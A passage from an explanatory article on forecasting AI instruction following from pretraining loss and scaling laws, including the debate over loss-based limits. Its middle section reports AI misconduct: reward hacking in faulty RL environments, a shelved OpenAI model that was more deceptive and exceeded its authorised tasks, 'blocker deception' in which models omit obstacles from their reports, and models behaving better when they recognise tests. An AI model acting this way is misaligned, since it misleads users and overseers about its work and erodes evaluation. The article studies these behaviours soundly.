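| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
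| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rise by 10.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence against using loss to predict performance than it seems. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering, but did not train GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o to do so. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o, as a forecast based on loss would predict. Loss may rank models well only when their post-training is similar.

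Among the recent Claude models, the loss fell by 0.025 and the score rose by 16.4 points from Fable 5 to the unreleased November model. We can't assume that each 0.01 reduction in loss adds 6.6 points, because post-training presumably improved over those months too, and the Sonnet models gained more than 10 points without any change in loss.

The wider evidence is consistent with post-training contributing a lot. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed in that period. The timing does not prove that post-training caused the faster progress, since companies were also changing other parts of their training.

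These scores measure capability, and a high score does not mean that a model follows instructions. Reinforcement learning could even improve capability while making instruction following worse. Suppose a prompt asks for a solution to an equation in under 100 words, but the grading program checks only the final number. A correct solution earns full reward however long it is, so the model learns to ignore the limit whenever extra length helps it reach the right answer. If the program also counted words, the same base model, with the same pretraining loss, would learn different behavior.

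### The case for loss, and Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had proposed that AI companies agree not to go below certain levels of pretraining loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Although they were arguing about regulation, both had to say what loss can predict.

According to 机器之心, Pachocki favours loss because it sums up broad ability in one number and, unlike ordinary benchmarks, does not reach a ceiling. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

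Kaplan accepts much of this and prefers loss to training compute as a guide to capability. He thinks better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that the size of a training run is now a poor guide. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. This supports measuring a base model's loss directly where possible, instead of inferring it from the compute budget with an old scaling law.

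His first objection to a limit based on loss is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his example that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

His second point is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or use a format that differs from the test text. This would not hurt sales, because customers do not choose models by their pretraining loss. In an extreme case from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could still be very capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give some real text a probability of zero.

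The same changes can happen inside a company, even though a forecaster there has no reason to cheat. If next year's model is trained to predict several tokens at once, its loss on single tokens may shift without a matching shift in ability. A conversion from loss to behaviour fitted to earlier models would then be wrong for the new one.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, artificial tasks in which a model earns rewards. A mistake in one can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers intended. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence linking faulty environments to some recent incidents.

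He also gives evidence that stronger base models respond better to post-training. Anthropic post-trained four models in the same batch, then ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers intend. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from weakest base to strongest | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
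| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

These four numbers may be the most useful in the article for this subject. Post-training varied less here than in any comparison between generations, and behaviour improved as the base model did. But the total improvement is about 16%, and four points cannot establish a law. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may explain part of its advantage. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

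Larsen and colleagues agree with him that loss leaves out too much, and think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a limit as one part of a wider agreement. They think a limit that misses the gains from post-training is incomplete but not harmful.

### Conduct in OpenAI's recent models

OpenAI's releases in late 2026 show how unevenly successive models can behave. In September, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

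The second problem is close to a failure of instruction following, because a user who authorises one task has implicitly told the model not to do others. Three years earlier, OpenAI had accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from small runs, but it found this problem by testing a finished model.

GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception" and devotes a section to it. On most alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

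An average over these tests would have shown little change, but a user who relies on the model to report problems would have been worse off. OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could report obstacles but often did not unless prompted. Testing the same model with and without those instructions would give quite different results, although the pretraining loss would be the same.

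Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the similar scores are reassuring. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could score the same as another model but behave worse in ordinary use.

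These results also don't show whether a lower pretraining loss helps or hurts instruction following, because the models compared differed in post-training and most of the tests measured honesty and restraint rather than compliance with a stated request. To isolate the effect of the base model, OpenAI would have to give an older and a newer base model the same post-training, then run the same tests on both with the same instructions in the prompt.

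## Making and checking a forecast of instruction following

A forecaster who wants to know how well a planned model will follow instructions can work through eight steps:

1. Name the behaviour and the rule for scoring it.
2. Fix the training text, the recipe and the post-training.
3. Train or choose a series of smaller models.
4. Fit a law for the loss.
5. Fit the score against loss or compute.
6. Hold out the largest models and predict them from the rest.
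7. Compare the result with simple baselines.
8. State an interval.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Instruction following may scale less regularly, so the checks in steps 6 and 7 matter more than the choice of formula.

### The behaviour and the score

A forecast needs a more specific target than "follows instructions", such as "keeps a reply under 100 words, as counted by a program, on 500 requests in three wordings". The wordings matter because one Qwen3.5 model almost always obeyed one version of an instruction and rarely obeyed another.

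It also helps to run the check on replies to the same requests with the word limit removed. Some of those replies will be short enough to pass anyway, and the share that pass is the floor. If all the small models score at the floor, the forecaster has no trend to extend.

The number of requests limits the precision of the score. The standard error of a score s on n independent requests is √(s(1 − s)/n). At a score of 31%, that is 2 percentage points with 541 requests and 6.5 points with 50.

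The scoring rule must also specify whether the model has to succeed once or every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. Fifty-two of the prompts contain strict formatting rules or prohibitions that go against a model's usual output. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of all the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

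These figures probably overstate how often models fail ordinary requests, because each family started with a prompt that at least one model had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well models follow instructions.

Accuracy on a single try and consistency over repeated tries need separate forecasts. If a model obeys 90% of the time, independently on each try, it obeys four times in a row 66% of the time. At 97%, it does so 89% of the time, so a 7-point gain in accuracy produces a 23-point gain in consistency. But a model that always obeys 97% of the prompts and never obeys the rest also has 97% accuracy on single tries, and its consistency is 97%. Since no formula converts one score into the other, the forecaster has to collect repeated answers from the small models and fit a second curve.

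### The recipe and the series of models

The training text has to stay the same throughout the series. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH. A developer who changes the mix can train one small model on the new text and check whether its score falls on the old curve. If it doesn't, the developer needs to refit the curve.

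Every model in the series should also get the post-training planned for the large one, because the same tuning can help a large model and hurt a small one.

Small models need little enough compute to tune thoroughly. When data grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 runs with 34 million. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues recommend making many runs at the smallest size and fewer at the larger ones. Errors at the two ends of the range matter most, because they tilt the fitted line. Lowering the learning rate during each run reduced the squared error of their loss forecast by 98%.

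Averaging repeated runs also makes forecasts more accurate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the scores of a series of models called Delphi on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The mean error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the forecast used one run for each compute budget instead of averaging up to three. Checkpoints saved during training are another source of data, and they take less compute than repeated runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that including them greatly improves the fit of a loss law.

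### How far to trust the loss forecast

A loss law can fit the small runs very well and still predict the large one poorly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) refitted the 2022 loss formula to four published sets of runs. For each set, they looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as the standard method's answer, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that difference comes from imperfect fitting, since the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

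A large difference between compute estimates can correspond to a small difference in loss, because the loss curve is nearly flat at that scale. The forecaster should therefore convert the range of compute estimates into nats of loss before deciding how much it matters.

Lourie and colleagues found the same weakness in their small runs. They fitted several laws to separate samples of runs, at sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. A long extrapolation depends mostly on that estimate.

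They also compared two positions for a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Placing these layers before each main computation (pre-norm) worked better than the alternative (post-norm) at every size they tested. When they fitted each design with its own irreducible loss, the curves crossed at a larger scale, beyond which post-norm did better. When they fitted both with the same irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data. Developers had reached the same conclusion years earlier, after nearly three years of work.

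Lourie and colleagues conclude that scaling laws exist in very small models, and that well-tuned small runs are good for comparing designs trained on the same text. They advise against choosing a design solely because it has the lowest extrapolated loss. They also think small runs are of little use for predicting the effect of new training data, because neither pretraining loss nor a scaling law fitted directly to task scores is reliable when the data changes.

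### A constructed example

Suppose five hypothetical models have losses of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 nats, and follow an instruction 10%, 11%, 14%, 20% and 31% of the time. A developer plans a model with a loss of 1.8 nats and wants to predict how often it will follow the instruction.

A least-squares straight line gives about 38%, and an exponential curve fitted to the logarithms of the scores gives about 49%. Both miss some of the five scores by more than 3 percentage points, because the scores start out nearly flat. Curves that start from a floor fit much better, and the table includes three, with floors fitted at about 8% or 9%. To test each curve, the forecaster hides the model with a loss of 2.2, refits the curve to the other four and predicts the hidden score.

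| Curve | Largest miss when fitted to all five (points) | Prediction for the hidden model (true score 31%) | Prediction at 1.8 from four models | Prediction at 1.8 from all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.6 | 22% | 29% | 38% |
| Exponential | 3.2 | 24% | 38% | 49% |
| S-shaped, levelling off at 60% | 0.1 | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| S-shaped, levelling off at 100% | 0.2 | 32% | 69% | 67% |
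| Exponential above a floor | 0.2 | 34% | 130% | 97% |

The first two curves miss the hidden model's score by 9 and 7 points, which is strong evidence against them because a test with 541 requests has a standard error of about 2 points. Their forecasts for the planned model also change by 9 and 11 points when the forecaster drops the hidden model. The translation forecasts of Caillaut and colleagues had the same weakness.

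The last curve passes the hidden-model test, but its forecast from four models is 130%, which is impossible, so its forecast of 97% from all five deserves little trust. The two S-shaped curves give stable forecasts, but these differ by 15 points because none of the small models scores close to the plateau.

Testing a sixth model, with a loss of 2.0, would help more than trying another formula. The two S-shaped curves predict scores of 43% and 48% for it, and the exponential above a floor predicts 53%. With 541 requests, the test could distinguish 43% from 53%, but it might not distinguish 48% from either.

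The sixth model might instead score 22%, even though all five curves predict that it will score higher than the previous model's 31%. Such reversals have occurred on real instruction tests, where larger models were more likely to default to a familiar answer. A held-out model can reveal a reversal only if it has begun by that model's size.

### When small models score near zero

Almost any curve fits scores that are close to zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to two small Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted nearly 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%.

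Their remedy is to make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words masked, and vary the share that it sees. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. Small models then score above zero, and the researchers fit a single law to all the results:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β1·C + β2·H + β3))

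Here C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). F is a minimum score, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and all the constants come from the fit. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. The law implicitly assumes that a given amount of help changes the score as much as a certain increase in scale.

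On GSM8K and two harder tests, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The average of the forecasts from the two simpler kinds of hint beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. From models with at most a thousandth of its compute, the law with help from a stronger model predicted this score to within 3 points, while the ordinary curve's prediction was 13 points too low.

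The tests all had worked solutions, and none measured instruction following. A forecaster could give a model the opening of a reply that obeys the instruction as a hint, but this might hide the failure under study. If a model tends to write a list after being told not to, starting its reply with three sentences of plain prose makes it more likely to continue in prose. The hint would then change the model's tendency to write lists as well as the difficulty of the task, and the forecaster would have to test the scaling law on held-out models to find out whether it still worked.

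### Loss on the task itself

Forecasters can also replace average loss with the loss on text that matters for the task. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a model ladder, a series of small models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data to make the forecast. The ladder had 16 models and used about 1% of the compute of the models it was meant to predict. The forecast takes the usual two steps, first predicting the loss, in this case on a test's correct answers, and then converting it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

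The predictions were within 2 points on four multiple-choice tests, and the average error was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data gave errors of more than 30 points. The forecasts were worse on tests where scores jumped around between neighbouring checkpoints, which a forecaster can check with little compute before the large run.

Instruction following is harder to forecast because a request usually has many good replies, and the loss is measured only on those that someone wrote down. Loss on correct solutions can also rank models badly. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it to rank seven weak models with nearly equal scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true order and 0 is chance, the ranking scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

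The token weights of Ge and colleagues cannot cover a new instruction, but the forecaster can record two losses for it, one on a reply that obeys and one on the habitual reply that does not. In the example of the clear sky, these would be the losses on "grey" and "blue". If the loss on "blue" falls faster than the loss on "grey" as models grow, the forecaster has a warning of a reversal while the average loss still looks good.

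### Observational scaling laws

A forecaster who cannot afford to train a series of models can use public ones instead, but different developers get different results from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) deals with this by replacing compute with ability factors calculated from standard test scores.

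They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families and looked for combinations of tests that captured most of the differences. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. To forecast a new task, they fitted

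ln[s / (1 − s)] = α + β1·S1 + β2·S2 + β3·S3

where s is the score on the task, S1 to S3 are a model's three factors, and α and the β's are fitted constants. Within one family, each factor rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in the slope and starting point of that line, so the forecaster can combine them in one fit.

Ruan and colleagues tested this fairly strictly by fitting the law to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicting the performance of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that others had called emergent, its predictions were much more accurate than those of a curve based on compute. They published their formulas in May 2024 and later found that they accurately predicted the performance of 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. In another test, they predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out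 tasks with many steps from the results of weaker models alone.

Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same accuracy as all 47, so the method requires testing only a few models. But its factors come from tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, and may leave out whatever makes a model follow an instruction that conflicts with its usual behavior. Ruan and colleagues also warn that some models may have seen test questions in training, and they did not study the effects of fine-tuning. To apply the method to instructions, a forecaster should run the new instruction test on each public model and hold out the strongest ones to check the forecast, as Ruan and colleagues did.

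### Baselines and the interval

A forecast is useful only if it beats a simple baseline. One baseline assumes that the next model will score the same as the last. In the constructed example, it predicts 20% for the hidden model and misses by 11 points, so the straight line, which misses by 9, is barely better. Another baseline is a curve fitted directly to compute. A method that uses task losses or ability factors is worth the extra work only if it beats this curve on held-out models.

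These checks are needed even when others have found a good scaling law for the same task, since only 39% of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined in 2025 followed a smooth curve.

The interval should cover the range of predictions from all the curves that pass the held-out test, as well as the error in the loss forecast. In the example, the S-curve that levels off at 100% is so steep near a loss of 1.8 that an error of 0.05 nats changes its prediction by 4 or 5 percentage points. The choice of curve matters more, since the two stable curves predict 52% and 67% and the less credible third predicts 97%.

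Before training begins, the forecaster could write down a range of 45% to 75% for single tries, along with the instruction, wordings, training text and post-training it assumes. The forecaster should add that a score near 97% is possible but poorly supported, and that the range does not cover a reversal. The range is a judgement, not a calculated confidence interval. If the decision depends on whether the score will be above 60%, the developer should first train the model with a loss of 2.0.
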